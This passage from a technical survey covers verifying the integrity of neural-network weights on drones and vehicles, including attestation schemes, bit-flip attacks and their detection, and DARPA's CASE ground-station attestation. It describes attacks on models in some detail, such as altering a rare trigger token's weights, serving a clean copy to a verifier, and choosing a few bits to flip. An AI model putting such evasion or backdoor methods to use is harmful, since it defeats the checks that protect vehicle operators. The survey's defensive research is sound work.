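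The test probably missed those flips because one input does not use every weight. A language model stores a separate row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and a test with one token uses only that token's row at the input. If an attacker changed only the row for a rare trigger word, the test could miss the change unless the verifier sent that word. Changes can also go undetected in vision networks, because many replace negative intermediate values with zero. If a change only turns one of those values from −2 into −3 for a given image, the output for that image stays the same.

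A full hash detects all of these changes. Gao and colleagues give two reasons why it may be unsuitable: the verifier may not have access to the model's file, and a harmless edit, such as a changed comment, also changes the hash. Neither reason is strong for a drone or a car, because its maker has the file and approves its exact bytes.

### False alarms

All unaltered, marked models passed in tests of DeepAttest and AttestLLM. The tolerance that lets small alterations through also helps prevent false alarms.

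TrustSeed has no such tolerance. It compares hashes of the model's internal values, so one changed digit would make the verifier reject a healthy device. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. Different chips and software versions add in different orders. According to *TAO* (2025), even repeated runs on the same graphics processor can differ slightly.

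Alsharkawy and colleagues assume that the same input and weights always give identical values, and report no test of false alarms. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note that exact agreement is possible if both sides use the same type of chip and suitable software. The verifier could therefore keep a board identical to the drone's. A model that calculates only with whole numbers would also avoid the problem, because the order of addition doesn't change their sum.

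The alternative is to accept small differences. Karvonen and colleagues designed a tolerant comparison of internal values that almost perfectly distinguished a language model from its 4-bit version after just two output tokens. But converting a model to 4 bits alters nearly all its weights, so the result is weak evidence that the method would detect one altered weight, whose effect might be no larger than ordinary rounding differences.

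### A clean copy kept for the test

As with the two-token sensors, an intruder could pass the check, or even a full hash, by presenting a clean copy of the model and running an altered one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the same trick in cloud services, where a dishonest provider recognises test questions and sends only those to the genuine model.

AttestLLM relies on the hypervisor to monitor the running model's memory and block the model if that memory changes. Zhang and colleagues give no test results for this defence, and they assume that the operating system is trustworthy. If the monitoring works as described, the device could hash the whole model once as it loads and rely on the hypervisor after that. This would detect every change to the weights without a watermark.

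TrustSeed relies on a time limit. The seed stays secret, but Alsharkawy and colleagues accept that an intruder may see the changed weights in memory and copy the changes to a clean model. They argue that this would take too long and the late answer would reveal the intruder, but they did not measure the delay or the normal variation in response time. On a drone, a poor radio link would add delays, so the TEE would have to time the test itself. A time limit also does not help if the TEE tests the clean copy and the altered model runs between tests. VECODI, the camera design by Kiri and colleagues, prevents this by locking the memory it has checked.

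Another solution is to check the weights as they enter the accelerator. *Tessera* (2026) presents a fast way to decrypt weights at that point. Encryption alone isn't enough, because someone with physical access to the memory can flip encrypted bits and corrupt the weights undetected. The paper outlines a fix, not yet part of its design, in which each block would carry a tag and a wrong tag would stop the transfer.

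### From language models to vehicles

DeepAttest was tested on image classifiers running on a desktop computer and a simulator, not on object detectors running on a vehicle's computer. AttestLLM and TrustSeed have published results only for language models. TrustSeed's timings are still relevant to drones because Skydio's X10 carries a Jetson Orin.

TrustSeed's speed advantage would probably shrink on a vision model. A language model uses most of its weights about once to process one token, so the test takes little more work than reading them. A vision network applies the same weights to many parts of the picture, so running it takes much more work relative to its size. By Chen and colleagues' figures, MobileNet performs 569 million multiplications and additions with 8.4 MB of weights, or about 68 per byte. Hashing takes the same time per byte for any model. For a drone's detector, one test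 would take at least as long as processing a frame.

Small vision models can use the exact check. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tsai, Abrar and Hariri, 2026) does this on the QCar, a small self-driving test vehicle. The car's computer periodically hashes the weights and configuration of the object detector YOLOv8 with SHA-256. If a hash is wrong, the car switches to a trusted backup. This is a better response for a moving vehicle than DeepAttest's blocked program or AttestLLM's reset, either of which could leave the vehicle without a detector.

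Nobody has published a test of any of the three designs on a network that steers a vehicle or robot. The closest work again concerns ownership. *FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023) fingerprints control networks trained by trial and error, and it identified stolen copies even after they had been modified. That helps in a dispute over theft, but a check that still recognises a modified controller can't show that the controller is unaltered. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) names safety certification as a second use for such marks, but a certificate for one exact set of weights would need a stricter check. Many control networks are smaller than an object detector, so a full hash should be practical for them too.

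## Weights altered in memory: bit flips and their detection

Bits can still flip in the working copy of the weights after a full hash check has passed, and the network may use that copy for hours. Accidental causes include radiation, ageing and the reduced voltage that designers use to save power (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026, *SANAI*). An attacker can also flip bits by disturbing the memory. Whatever the cause, the bit usually stays wrong until the device reloads the model or restarts.

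### One flipped bit

The eight bits of a signed 8-bit weight have the place values −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The weight 5 is 00000101, because 4 + 1 = 5. If the top bit flips, the memory holds 10000101:

−128 + 4 + 1 = −123

If the lowest bit flips instead, the weight becomes 4, which hardly matters. At the earlier toy detector's scale of 0.01, the top-bit flip turns a weight of 0.05 into −1.23. A weight that barely counted now has as much influence as the detector's largest one, often in the wrong direction.

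Random bit flips usually have little effect on a network's output. Only one bit in eight is a weight's most significant bit, many weights have almost no effect on the result, and each output is a sum of so many products that one wrong product often barely changes it. *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) reports that 100 random flips reduced a network's accuracy by less than 1% in experiments from 2019.

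In the same experiments, flipping 13 chosen bits cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 93 million bits of weights, from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. A random flip has about one chance in seven million of hitting one of those 13 bits. Other combinations also do damage, but accidental flips seldom hit the bits that matter, while an attacker who knows which bits those are needs very few flips.

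### From simulation to real computers

The 2019 results came mostly from changing the weights in software. In 2020 Fan Yao and colleagues carried out a similar attack on a computer's physical memory while a model was running, and several groups have since done so in other ways. In November 2026 Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues reported in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* that an attacker who didn't know the parameters had reduced eight of nine models to about chance accuracy on a real computer.

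That computer was a desktop, and the attacker already had a program running on it. On a drone or in a car, an attacker would first have to get software onto the computer or get hold of the hardware.

Bit flips can also damage the code that runs the network. In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) reversed, one at a time, all 154,554 conditional branches in a mathematics library that many networks use. Only 85 reversals made an image classifier less accurate, and another 148 made it crash or hang. Harmful bits are rare in code too, but a check that covers only the weights would miss flips in the code.

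### What a checksum misses

A parity bit records whether the number of ones in a group of bits is odd or even. Checking it detects any odd number of flips, but two flips cancel out and go undetected.

A checksum adds up the numbers in a group. RADAR, the detector Li and colleagues designed, keeps only two bits of this sum. It divides the sum by 256 and by 128, rounds both results down, and records whether each is even (0) or odd (1). The table shows a group of four weights.

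| Change | Weights | Sum | Two-bit record | Noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, −20, 12, 7 | 4 | 00 | |
| One top bit | −123, −20, 12, 7 | −124 | 11 | Yes |
| Two top bits, same direction | −123, −20, −116, 7 | −252 | 10 | Yes |
| Two top bits, opposite directions | −123, 108, 12, 7 | 4 | 00 | No |
| One lowest bit | 4, −20, 12, 7 | 3 | 00 | No |

Storing the whole sum would catch the lowest-bit flip, but not the two opposite flips, which leave the sum unchanged. RADAR uses a secret key to decide which weights to add and which to subtract, making such pairs harder to exploit. If the device subtracts the second weight, the two flips in the table shift the sum by −256, and the record changes. RADAR also builds each group from weights that are far apart in memory, so an attacker can't easily tell which ones share a checksum.

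On ResNet-18, RADAR detected about 95% of the chosen bit flips. Its records took 5.6 KB, and its checks added 1.8% to the running time in a simulation of a small Arm processor. A cyclic redundancy check, a standard error-detecting code, needed 36.4 KB and added about five times as much time.

### A detector based on hashes

*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) uses an 8-bit hash of each checked layer. The device goes through the layer's weights in a secret order. It combines each weight with the running hash, then uses the result to look up the new hash in a table of the numbers 0 to 255 in shuffled order.

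If one weight has changed, the final hash is always wrong, because no two values lead to the same table entry. If several weights in a layer have changed, there is a 1 in 256 chance that a later change cancels an earlier one. An attack that changes several weights in each of two checked layers escapes detection about once in 65,536 attempts.

HASHTAG saves time by checking only the layers where changes do the most harm. In simulated attacks on six image classifiers, it had to check between one and five layers to detect every attack. For MobileNetV2, the network with the most layers, checking three layers caught 96.2% of attacks and checking five caught them all. HASHTAG raised no false alarms, because unchanged weights always give the same hash. On a Jetson TX2, an older board from the same family as those in today's drones, the check took at most 1.8 milliseconds and less than 1% of the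 time needed for an inference.

These results depend on the attacker choosing the expected layers. Javaheripi and Koushanfar left random flips out of their threat model because these do little harm, so HASHTAG would not detect a radiation error in an unchecked layer. An ordinary SHA-256 hash of the whole model would detect it, but a small computer like the Raspberry Pi described earlier is far too slow to compute one for every frame.

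### The limits of error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. A common version adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets it correct one flip in each group and detect two. This works well against accidental flips, which seldom hit the same group several times before the memory corrects the error. Three or more flips in a group can go undetected or cause the memory to change a correct bit. An attacker may be able to concentrate flips in one group, and Abumandour and colleagues note that researchers have produced flips on error-correcting memory.

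Codes that correct more bit flips take much more space. In a 127-bit block, a code that corrects four flips uses 28 check bits and leaves 99 bits for the weights. One that corrects twelve uses 77 check bits and leaves only 50. BARE-AI and SANAI, two designs from late 2026, are meant to avoid this overhead in different ways.

### BARE-AI: watching what the layers produce

Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, published their design in October. It never reads the weights to detect an attack. Small counters in the AI accelerator, the circuit that runs the network, monitor the numbers each layer produces. The design then works in four steps:

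1. Before deployment, the developer records normal statistics for each layer, such as the average output, the spread and the share of outputs close to zero.
2. During use, a tiny neural network on the chip compares the current statistics with the normal ones and decides whether the model has been damaged.
3. If so, the device calculates how far each layer has moved from its normal profile and selects the layers that stand out.
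4. In those layers, it resets every weight that lies unusually far from the layer's average to that average.

The score in step 3 is the average relative change. If the share of near-zero outputs falls from 50% to 30% and the spread rises from 2.0 to 2.4, the changes are 40% and 20%, and the layer scores 0.3.

For step 4, suppose a layer's weights average 0 with a standard deviation of 20. The altered weight of −123 is more than six standard deviations from the average, so the device resets it to 0. Zero is much closer to the original 5, but it isn't the approved value.

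| Model | Flips | Accuracy before | After attack | After repair | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, images | 20 | 75.3% | 5.2% | 72.5% | 98.1% |
| MobileNetV2, images | 20 | 78.0% | 20.0% | 74.0% | 91.0% |
| ViT-B, images | 20 | 85.0% | 25.0% | 81.0% | 93.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, language | 100 | 67.3% | 22.0% | 27.0% | 82.0% |
| BERT-Large, language | 200 | 91.0% | 1.25% | 9% | 74.0% |

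The repair works well for most of the image models and poorly for the language models, where small errors build up from layer to layer. It also worked poorly against an attack that reversed the signs of large weights. When the average weight is near zero, reversing a weight's sign barely changes its distance from that average, so the repair can't distinguish it from a healthy large weight. In one such test, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 29.3% and recovered only to 46.9%. Elsewhere in the paper, Rahaman's team reports a "recovery accuracy" of 94.1% for the same model at the same damaged accuracy. That exceeds the undamaged model's accuracy, so it is probably a different measure, and 46.9% is the safer figure to use.

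BARE-AI raised false alarms in about 3% to 4% of cases in tests with a few random bit flips. If that rate applied to every frame from a 30-frame-a-second camera, a drone would get about one false alarm a second and would have to wait for several alarms in a row before acting, which would delay its response to a real attack. Fog or snow might raise the rate by changing what the layers produce. The detector carried over from one set of test images to another with about 95% accuracy, but the team leaves harmless changes in the input to future work.

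Nobody has built the chip, so the team measured detection by imitating the counters in software on a graphics card. Using chip-design software, they estimated that the counters would add less than 3% to energy use, less than 4% to chip area and about 10% to the time per inference. Using only 20 counters cuts the extra time to about 6%, with a detection rate of 93.6%. The drone detector takes 23 milliseconds a frame, so a 10% increase would use 2.3 of the 10 milliseconds left before the next frame. The overhead stays the same however many bits an attacker flips, unlike that of an error-correcting code. But the counters have to be part of the accelerator, so the full design can't be added to drones already in service.

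### SANAI: check bits hidden in the weights

SANAI, published in November by a team that includes some of BARE-AI's designers, uses a strong error-correcting code but stores the check bits inside the model. The developer first measures which layers are most sensitive to flips. The language-model version then calculates 88 check bits for the top four bits of each weight in a group of 12 from these layers. The code can correct up to 12 flips in each group.

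SANAI stores the check bits in the low-order bits of less sensitive layers. In the simplest version, it inverts or keeps each check bit according to a secret key, then writes it over the lowest bit of a weight. Storing a 1 in the weight 84, for example, changes it to 85, which has almost no effect on the network. When the device reads the model, it uses the key to recover the check bits, then uses them to correct the damaged weights.

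The key can also scatter neighbouring weights across different groups. With a lighter code that corrects four flips per group, the same 500-flip attack on ResNet-18 gave very different results:

| Arrangement | Most flips in one group | Groups beyond repair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring weights together | 14 | 22 | 10.1% |
| Scattered by the key | 3 | 0 | 94.9% |

Rahaman and colleagues tested SANAI on ten image networks and ten language models. They also measured how it copes with very high rates of random errors, such as a chip might produce at too low a voltage:

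| Protected model | No flips | 6% of bits flipped | 12% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images | 95.1% | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.8% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.6% | 85.3% | 77.9% |

Without protection, the same ResNet-18 was no more accurate than chance once 8% of its bits had flipped. The team summarises its protected models as staying within about one percentage point of normal accuracy with up to 12% of bits flipped, but ViT-B/16 lost almost eight points. Language models also lost more than one point on a multiple-choice knowledge test. With 6% of bits flipped, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 77.9% to 51.9%, partly because some of its check bits were in the damaged layers.

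These tests flipped bits only in the protected layers and not in the layers that hold the check bits, but radiation affects both. When the team damaged both kinds of layer at a rate of 12%, ResNet-18 scored 89.3%, still far better than the unprotected model's 10.8%.

SANAI stores its check bits in the layers it doesn't protect, so it needs no extra memory but can't protect the whole model. With 8-bit weights, the check bits fit only if SANAI protects less than about 48% of the model, and 4-bit weights leave too little room for them. Flips in the unprotected layers can still ruin the model's accuracy. In one attack that flipped 500 bits in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the code corrected every protected weight, but accuracy was still only 1.5% because the flips had also damaged the unprotected 90% of the model.

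The hardware for SANAI also exists only as a design. The checker reads weights on their way to the accelerator and would add 0.41% to the chip's area and 0.63% to its power use, without delaying the network. It uses a smaller code than the main experiments and only raises an alarm, leaving the correction to software. A version that corrected weights directly needed a 140 KB buffer. When a block had more flips than the code could handle, this version miscorrected it almost half the time.

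SANAI changes low-order bits throughout the model, so the version with check bits is the one to test, sign and use for the reference value.

### Moving the weights out of the attacker's aim

ObfusBFA inserts dummy layers and neurons that leave the network's outputs unchanged but move the real weights to new places in memory. An attacker who planned the flips for the original layout then hits more or less random bits. The layout changes each time the model loads, and Yan and colleagues suggest renewing it about every ten minutes. ObfusBFA does not detect or repair any damage that flips still cause.

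In a test with German traffic signs, 30 chosen bit flips cut a classifier's accuracy from 84.3% to 18.1%. With the ObfusBFA defense, accuracy was 84.4%. ObfusBFA also reduced the success rate of attacks aimed at one particular wrong answer from at least 77% to between 0% and 21%. It added 6.6% to the running time of a small network.

HASHTAG is better suited than ObfusBFA to a device that has to report its state, because it can signal that something has changed. ObfusBFA can prevent harm that a detector would detect only afterwards, and it also protects program code. But it does not protect against radiation, whose flips are already random, and its layout changes would make any measurement of the model in memory differ from the reference value. It also relies on random flips being nearly harmless, an assumption that Abumandour and colleagues argue their attack breaks.

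### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows that RADAR mainly protects the top bits of each weight can flip other bits, but doing similar damage to a small network then took about 30 flips rather than 10. A third bit in each RADAR record also protects the next bit down. BARE-AI still detected about 94% of attacks designed to keep its statistics looking normal. Against ObfusBFA, attackers who also flipped the bits around each target reduced one network's accuracy only from 84% to 75%.

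How well SANAI protects the weights depends on keeping its key secret. With neighbouring weights grouped together, an attacker who knew the code needed roughly 600 errors to do the damage that 26 flips did to the unprotected language model. With the weights scattered by a secret key, even 1,300 errors had no lasting effect. An attacker who has the key can overload the groups again, though each error does less damage than under the neighbouring arrangement. The key therefore needs the same protection as an attestation key, including against voltage faults like those that exposed Tesla's keys.

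All of these defences depend on keeping some secret or record on the device out of the attacker's reach. Small records can stay in the processor's on-chip memory, which is harder to disturb than the large separate memory that holds the weights. A more practical problem is that most of the defences Abumandour and colleagues reviewed protect only the weights, although a network has other stored parameters that affect its answers. A designer who adopts one of these checks should extend it to all the stored parameters.

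### Repair or reload while the vehicle moves

When a device detects altered weights, it can patch them immediately or load a clean copy from storage. RADAR, a defense by Li and colleagues, patches them by setting every weight in a damaged group to zero. Ten bit flips cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.18%. Zeroing the damaged groups restored it to 60.7%, or to 66.3% with smaller groups, which need more storage.

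A patched model differs from the approved one, and nobody has tested what it now misses. The lost nine points could fall mostly on one kind of object, such as pedestrians. SANAI does better because it restores the exact bits it protects, but it does not correct flips in the unprotected bits. Only reloading a clean copy is sure to return the whole model to its known good state.

Reloading a small network can be quick. At an assumed reading speed of 200 MB a second, the 8.4 MB MobileNet loads in 42 milliseconds, little more than one frame. A car at 100 km/h travels just over a metre in that time. Hashing the copy as well would take the Raspberry Pi about two seconds, and the car would travel about 56 metres before the detector was running again. A faster processor shortens the delay, and authenticated decryption can reject an altered copy as it loads. An 8 GB language model would take 40 seconds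 to read, even without hashing.

Reloading is therefore usually better for a small detector, with the vehicle ignoring the detector's output until the clean copy is running. Reloading is also safer after a false alarm, because it loses only a frame or two, whereas BARE-AI's repair could alter undamaged weights. For a large model, such a repair may be useful during the seconds the vehicle needs to slow down or reach a safe place to land.

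Neither method removes the cause of the bit flips. If the alarm returns soon after a reload, the memory chip may be failing or the attack may still be under way, and another clean copy would be corrupted in the same way. The vehicle then needs a backup that doesn't use that memory.

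## A drone that checks its ground station: DARPA's CASE demonstration

A drone whose software and weights are intact can still fly to the wrong place if someone has tampered with the computer that sends its flight plans. To guard against this, researchers from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, the University of Kansas and several other groups built a surveillance drone that accepts flight plans only from a ground station that has passed attestation. Here the drone is the verifier and the ground station supplies the evidence. The work was part of Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency.

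### The gate, the filters and the monitors

CASE grew out of an earlier DARPA project, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). HACMS showed that formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check software, could make real aircraft, including an unmanned military helicopter, much harder to hack. Cofer, Amundson and colleagues explain in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (2022) that CASE set out to automate that work. Their toolset, BriefCASE, takes an engineer's model of a system's components and connections, checks it for weak points and adds protective components.

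The drone's mission computer originally ran four programs: the radio software, a flight planner, a program that divided plans into waypoints, and a serial link to the separate flight control computer. The analysis tools identified the ground station and the planner as the main sources of attack, which led to seven new security requirements. To meet them, the team added:

- an attestation manager, which requests evidence from a ground station and judges it;
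- a gate, which passes on messages only from stations that the attestation manager has put on its trusted list;
- three filters, which block badly formed messages from the radio, and a fourth that does the same for the planner's output;
- a geofence monitor, which raises an alert if a plan enters a forbidden zone or leaves a permitted one;
- a response monitor, which raises an alert if the planner stops responding.

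The filters guard against damaged messages, which even a trusted station can send by accident, while the gate guards against well-formed messages from an impostor. The trusted list holds identifiers, so the gate also depends on nobody else being able to use a trusted station's identifier.

### A kernel with proved isolation

The planner already ran on Linux and would have been expensive to rewrite, so the team put Linux and the planner into a virtual machine on top of the seL4 microkernel. A microkernel is a very small operating system core that does little more than divide memory and processor time between programs and carry messages between them.

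Mathematicians and engineers have proved that seL4's code meets its specification, and that a program running on seL4 cannot, without permission, alter or read another program's data or interfere with its access to resources. The proofs run to more than a million lines and are checked by computer. Because of these protections, an intruder who takes over the drone's planner still can't rewrite the gate or the geofence monitor. BriefCASE also checks that the design contains no connection that bypasses a filter. A fixed timetable gives each program its own share of processor time, so a hijacked planner cannot use the time reserved for the others.

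These guarantees cover the kernel, not the programs that run on it. The filters have a separate proof, in which a tool generated their code from a specification and proved that the two match, down to the binary file. But the generated code sometimes pauses to clear unused memory, which Cofer and colleagues warn could be a problem where timing must be strictly predictable.

The finished software ran on an ODROID-XU4, a small single-board computer. Cofer and colleagues report in general terms that it withstood various cyberattacks.

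### Why one measuring program sits outside Linux

The ground station needed larger changes than the drone because it had to produce trustworthy evidence about itself. It ran the same kind of flight planner on Linux. Petz, Jurgensen and Alexander began by adding a measuring program, UserAM, to this Linux system, as they describe in *Design and Formal Verification of a Copland-based Attestation Protocol* (2021). UserAM can examine the planner in detail because it runs beside the planner.

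That position also makes UserAM vulnerable, because an intruder with the same privileges could falsify its measurements or steal its signing key, and malware hidden in the Linux kernel could deceive it. The researchers therefore moved the ground station's Linux into a virtual machine on seL4 and placed another measuring program, PlatformAM, outside the virtual machine. PlatformAM can inspect Linux, and seL4's isolation prevents a compromised Linux kernel from interfering with PlatformAM.

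### The order of the measurements

When an unfamiliar ground station contacts the drone, the check runs as follows:

1. The drone sends UserAM a nonce and the list of measurements it wants. UserAM passes the request to PlatformAM.
2. PlatformAM reads the boot image, the copy of seL4 and its components that the station loaded at start-up.
3. PlatformAM measures the running Linux kernel and UserAM, then signs the results.
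4. UserAM measures the flight planner and the environment in which it runs, then signs the whole bundle.
5. The drone checks the evidence against the reference values. If everything matches, it adds the station to the gate's trusted list.

The station measures each component before the drone has to rely on that component's measurements of something else. If UserAM measured the planner before PlatformAM measured UserAM, an intruder who had altered both the planner and UserAM could have UserAM report that the planner was healthy, then restore UserAM before PlatformAM measured it. The drone would then trust a station whose planner was still corrupt. In the order the station uses, the intruder has to leave UserAM intact until PlatformAM has measured it, then corrupt it before it finishes measuring the planner. The attack is still possible, but the intruder has far less time.

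The researchers wrote the protocol in Copland, a language for specifying which program measures what, where and in which order. Thomas and colleagues point out that the IETF's attestation standard does not specify these details. Petz's group also proved that the program that carries out Copland protocols follows the specified order.

PlatformAM signs its results before they pass through Linux on their way to the drone, because an intruder in Linux could otherwise rewrite them. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024) generalises this point. It gives a method for finding every component that could alter a measurement before the verifier sees it, and a procedure for rewriting a Copland protocol to leave as few opportunities for tampering as possible.

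### From 74 attacks to two

To test the design, Petz and colleagues used a program from the research organisation MITRE that searches for successful attacks. It assumes an intruder who can corrupt and repair components at will, and lists every essentially different way to corrupt the planner or its environment undetected. It found 74 such attacks when no assumptions were made about the ground station's architecture. In one of them, the intruder corrupts UserAM just after PlatformAM has measured it, uses it to report falsely on the planner's environment, and then repairs UserAM.

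The researchers then added what they believed about the architecture:

| Assumption | Justification |
|---|---|
| Nobody can corrupt the boot image | Only privileged start-up code can write to its storage |
| PlatformAM can be corrupted only through the boot image | seL4 isolates it |
| UserAM can be corrupted only through the Linux kernel | It contains only a few specific measuring functions |
| Other programs in Linux cannot affect the planner, apart from its own environment | The architecture lists what each component depends on |
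| Nobody corrupts the Linux kernel during the check | PlatformAM has just measured it |

In the two remaining attacks, the intruder alters either the planner or its environment after UserAM has measured it but before the drone uses the resulting flight plan. This is again the gap between check and use, and no ordering of the measurements can close it.

The program counts kinds of attack but does not measure how likely or difficult each one is, so the fall from 74 to two does not show how much safer the station became. Most of the reduction also comes from the assumptions, so the result depends on how accurate they are.

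The assumption about the kernel is the most doubtful. Petz and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on a running kernel are feasible, but argue that PlatformAM's measurement is good enough evidence that the kernel will stay sound for the short time UserAM needs. That is reasonable against an intruder who has not yet found a way in. An intruder who already has a working attack could wait for the kernel measurement to finish, take over the kernel, falsify UserAM's results and then restore everything. Software can do this quickly, and the intruder could tell when the measurement was over because PlatformAM's reply arrives in Linux.

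The assumption about UserAM is also hard to reconcile with the reason for building PlatformAM. PlatformAM was built because an intruder with the same privileges as UserAM might tamper with it without touching the kernel. Keeping UserAM small makes flaws less likely but does not separate it from other programs.

Later work from the same university deals with both problems more fully. The email gateway that Thomas and colleagues built uses SELinux, a set of access rules inside the Linux kernel, to keep other programs away from the critical ones. The rules are fixed at start-up, so an intruder has to corrupt the kernel to change them. To check the kernel itself, they describe LKIM, a tool that repeatedly examines the running kernel's control flow and data structures. An intruder may get in through an unknown flaw, but staying in control requires lasting changes, and the kernel has a limited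 number of places for them. LKIM is therefore good at finding intruders who stay, though it can miss those who leave before the next measurement.

The CASE analysis also assumes that the hardware would give PlatformAM convincing proof that the right seL4 image had started. Petz and colleagues did not build this part, and the attacks on Tesla's computers show how much can go wrong during boot.

### Rare deep checks and frequent shallow ones

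The two remaining attacks are harder if the drone repeats the check often, preferably at unpredictable times. But measuring a kernel is slow and can freeze the system during the measurement. Petz and colleagues therefore split the protocol into a deep check, which covers the boot image, the kernel and UserAM, and a shallow check, which covers only the planner and its environment. The drone requests deep checks rarely and shallow ones often.

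Suppose a deep check takes 20 seconds and a shallow one takes half a second. Running both every minute would occupy the ground station for about a third of the time. With a deep check every 30 minutes and a shallow one every ten seconds, the share is much smaller:

(20 + 180 × 0.5) ÷ 1,800 ≈ 6%

Shallow checks would then detect a lasting change to the planner within about ten seconds. A change to the kernel could go unnoticed for half an hour, and it would also make the shallow checks less reliable, because UserAM depends on the kernel. If an intruder took over the kernel one minute after a deep check, more than 170 shallow checks could report a healthy planner before the next deep check. The interval between deep checks should therefore depend on how long the operator can tolerate a compromised kernel. Every check also needs a working radio link.

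### Harmful commands from a healthy ground station

Attestation would not stop a disgruntled employee from sending harmful orders through an intact ground station. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, the University of Central Florida and Carnegie Mellon University addressed this case in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025). They assumed an attacker who controls the ground station and has also broken into the drone's network software.

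Their design runs the network software and the autopilot in separate virtual machines on seL4. Messages pass between them through a small area of shared memory, and a monitor called DATUM checks each command before the autopilot receives it. The isolation prevents hijacked network software from bypassing DATUM. The study calls the monitor an "attestor", but it only checks whether messages obey a set of rules and produces no evidence about the state of any software.

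The researchers tested it on three attacks that use valid commands in MAVLink, a widely used protocol for controlling drones:

- **Unsafe settings.** The autopilot PX4 checks each setting against its own limit but ignores how settings affect one another. It accepts a maximum pitch rate of up to 1,800 degrees a second, although earlier research had crashed a simulated drone at 221 when certain other settings were high.
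- **A parachute at the wrong time.** The documentation for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, says that the drone must not be climbing when it releases its parachute. The software did not enforce this.
- **Leftover waypoints.** Some software assumes that a ground station will send exactly as many waypoints as it has announced. In a reported incident, a failed upload left old waypoints in memory, and the drone later began to follow them instead of its new mission.

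The monitor recognised all three. Its rules were written for known attacks, so the test gives little evidence of how it would handle attacks that nobody has written a rule for. Strict rules can also block a good decision. Amorim and colleagues give the example of a skilled pilot who breaks the rules by releasing the parachute to slow the drone before a head-on collision.

They measured the costs in simulation, with between 5,000 and 10,000 messages per configuration:

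| Configuration | PX4 delay | PX4 memory | ArduPilot delay | ArduPilot memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux only | 1.0 ms | 90 MB | 3.4 ms | 39 MB |
| With seL4 isolation | 6.7 ms | 121 MB | 3.8 ms | 71 MB |
| With isolation and monitor | 6.9 ms | 135 MB | 4.1 ms | 85 MB |

The monitor adds only about a quarter of a millisecond. Nearly all of PX4's extra delay comes from the isolation, and Amorim and colleagues attribute it mainly to the virtual machines repeatedly checking shared memory for new messages. A better way to exchange data would require changes to the Linux kernel. For ArduPilot, the increase from isolation is smaller than the measurement uncertainty. A seven-millisecond delay hardly matters for a pilot's command, but it could matter for sensor readings that the autopilot needs hundreds of times a second.

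DATUM uses 14 MB of memory, a lot for the small processors in many flight controllers. In *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors*, Amorim, Gazzillo and colleagues (2026) replaced it with Platum, which generates a monitor in C. The monitor's own data takes up a few hundred bytes. In a simulated upload of 100 waypoints, the total delay was 13 microseconds with Platum and 57 with DATUM. So far, Platum covers only mission uploads, and the researchers have not yet proved that the generated monitor accepts only the message sequences its specification allows.

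### What measuring a learned planner would add

Neither CASE nor the Idaho study attested a neural network. CASE measured an existing flight planning program, and the Idaho team protected ordinary autopilots.

If the ground station used a learned planner, UserAM could hash its weights in step 4, together with the program and its configuration. Weights are easier to check during use than most of a program's working memory because they should not change, so one reference value stays valid. The hash should cover the copy in use, so that it also catches bit flips. If that copy were in a graphics processor's own memory, UserAM would need a trustworthy way to read it. The weights would also be a new target in the attack analysis. By the same reasoning, there would presumably be a third undetected attack, in which the intruder changes the weights after they are measured.

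The station would have to sign each flight plan together with the model's hash to tie the plan to the approved weights, as the VECODI camera does with its results. The gate would still let through plans from a planner whose approved weights contained a backdoor.

The filters and the geofence monitor would then be more valuable than the gate, because they check the plan, whatever produced it. They would still miss many bad plans, such as one that circles the wrong building but is well formed and stays inside the permitted zone.

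CASE treats the drone's own planner as untrusted, isolating it and checking its output rather than attesting it. This would be a good starting point for a learned onboard planner, since nobody has to prove that the weights are harmless. Attestation would add a way to detect a substituted model whose plans are plausible enough to pass the monitors.

### INSPECTA and the attestation of the development process

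CASE ended with a demonstration on the avionics of the CH-47F transport helicopter, in a Collins laboratory. Product engineers with no experience of formal methods used BriefCASE to add a wireless network for pilots' and soldiers' tablets, and each tablet had to pass attestation before joining. Cofer and colleagues report that the engineers finished on time and within budget. But seL4's proofs had not been updated for the helicopter's processor board, so isolation on the helicopter did not have the same mathematical backing as on the drone.

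The successor project is INSPECTA, part of a DARPA programme that aims to make formal methods usable by ordinary software developers. Cofer (2024), in *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*, names a small tube-launched US Army drone as its intended application. A year later, the team ran Collins's RapidEdge autonomy software, unmodified, in a virtual machine on seL4. Cofer (2025), in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, reports that the software completed a simulated surveillance mission with several drones, using a real processor board for part of the system. Two of the RapidEdge applications did not fit on the single processor core available and ran elsewhere in the simulation. The team still planned to add a file system check, a network guard and a behaviour monitor, so this version isolated the autonomy software but did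 not check whether anyone had altered it.

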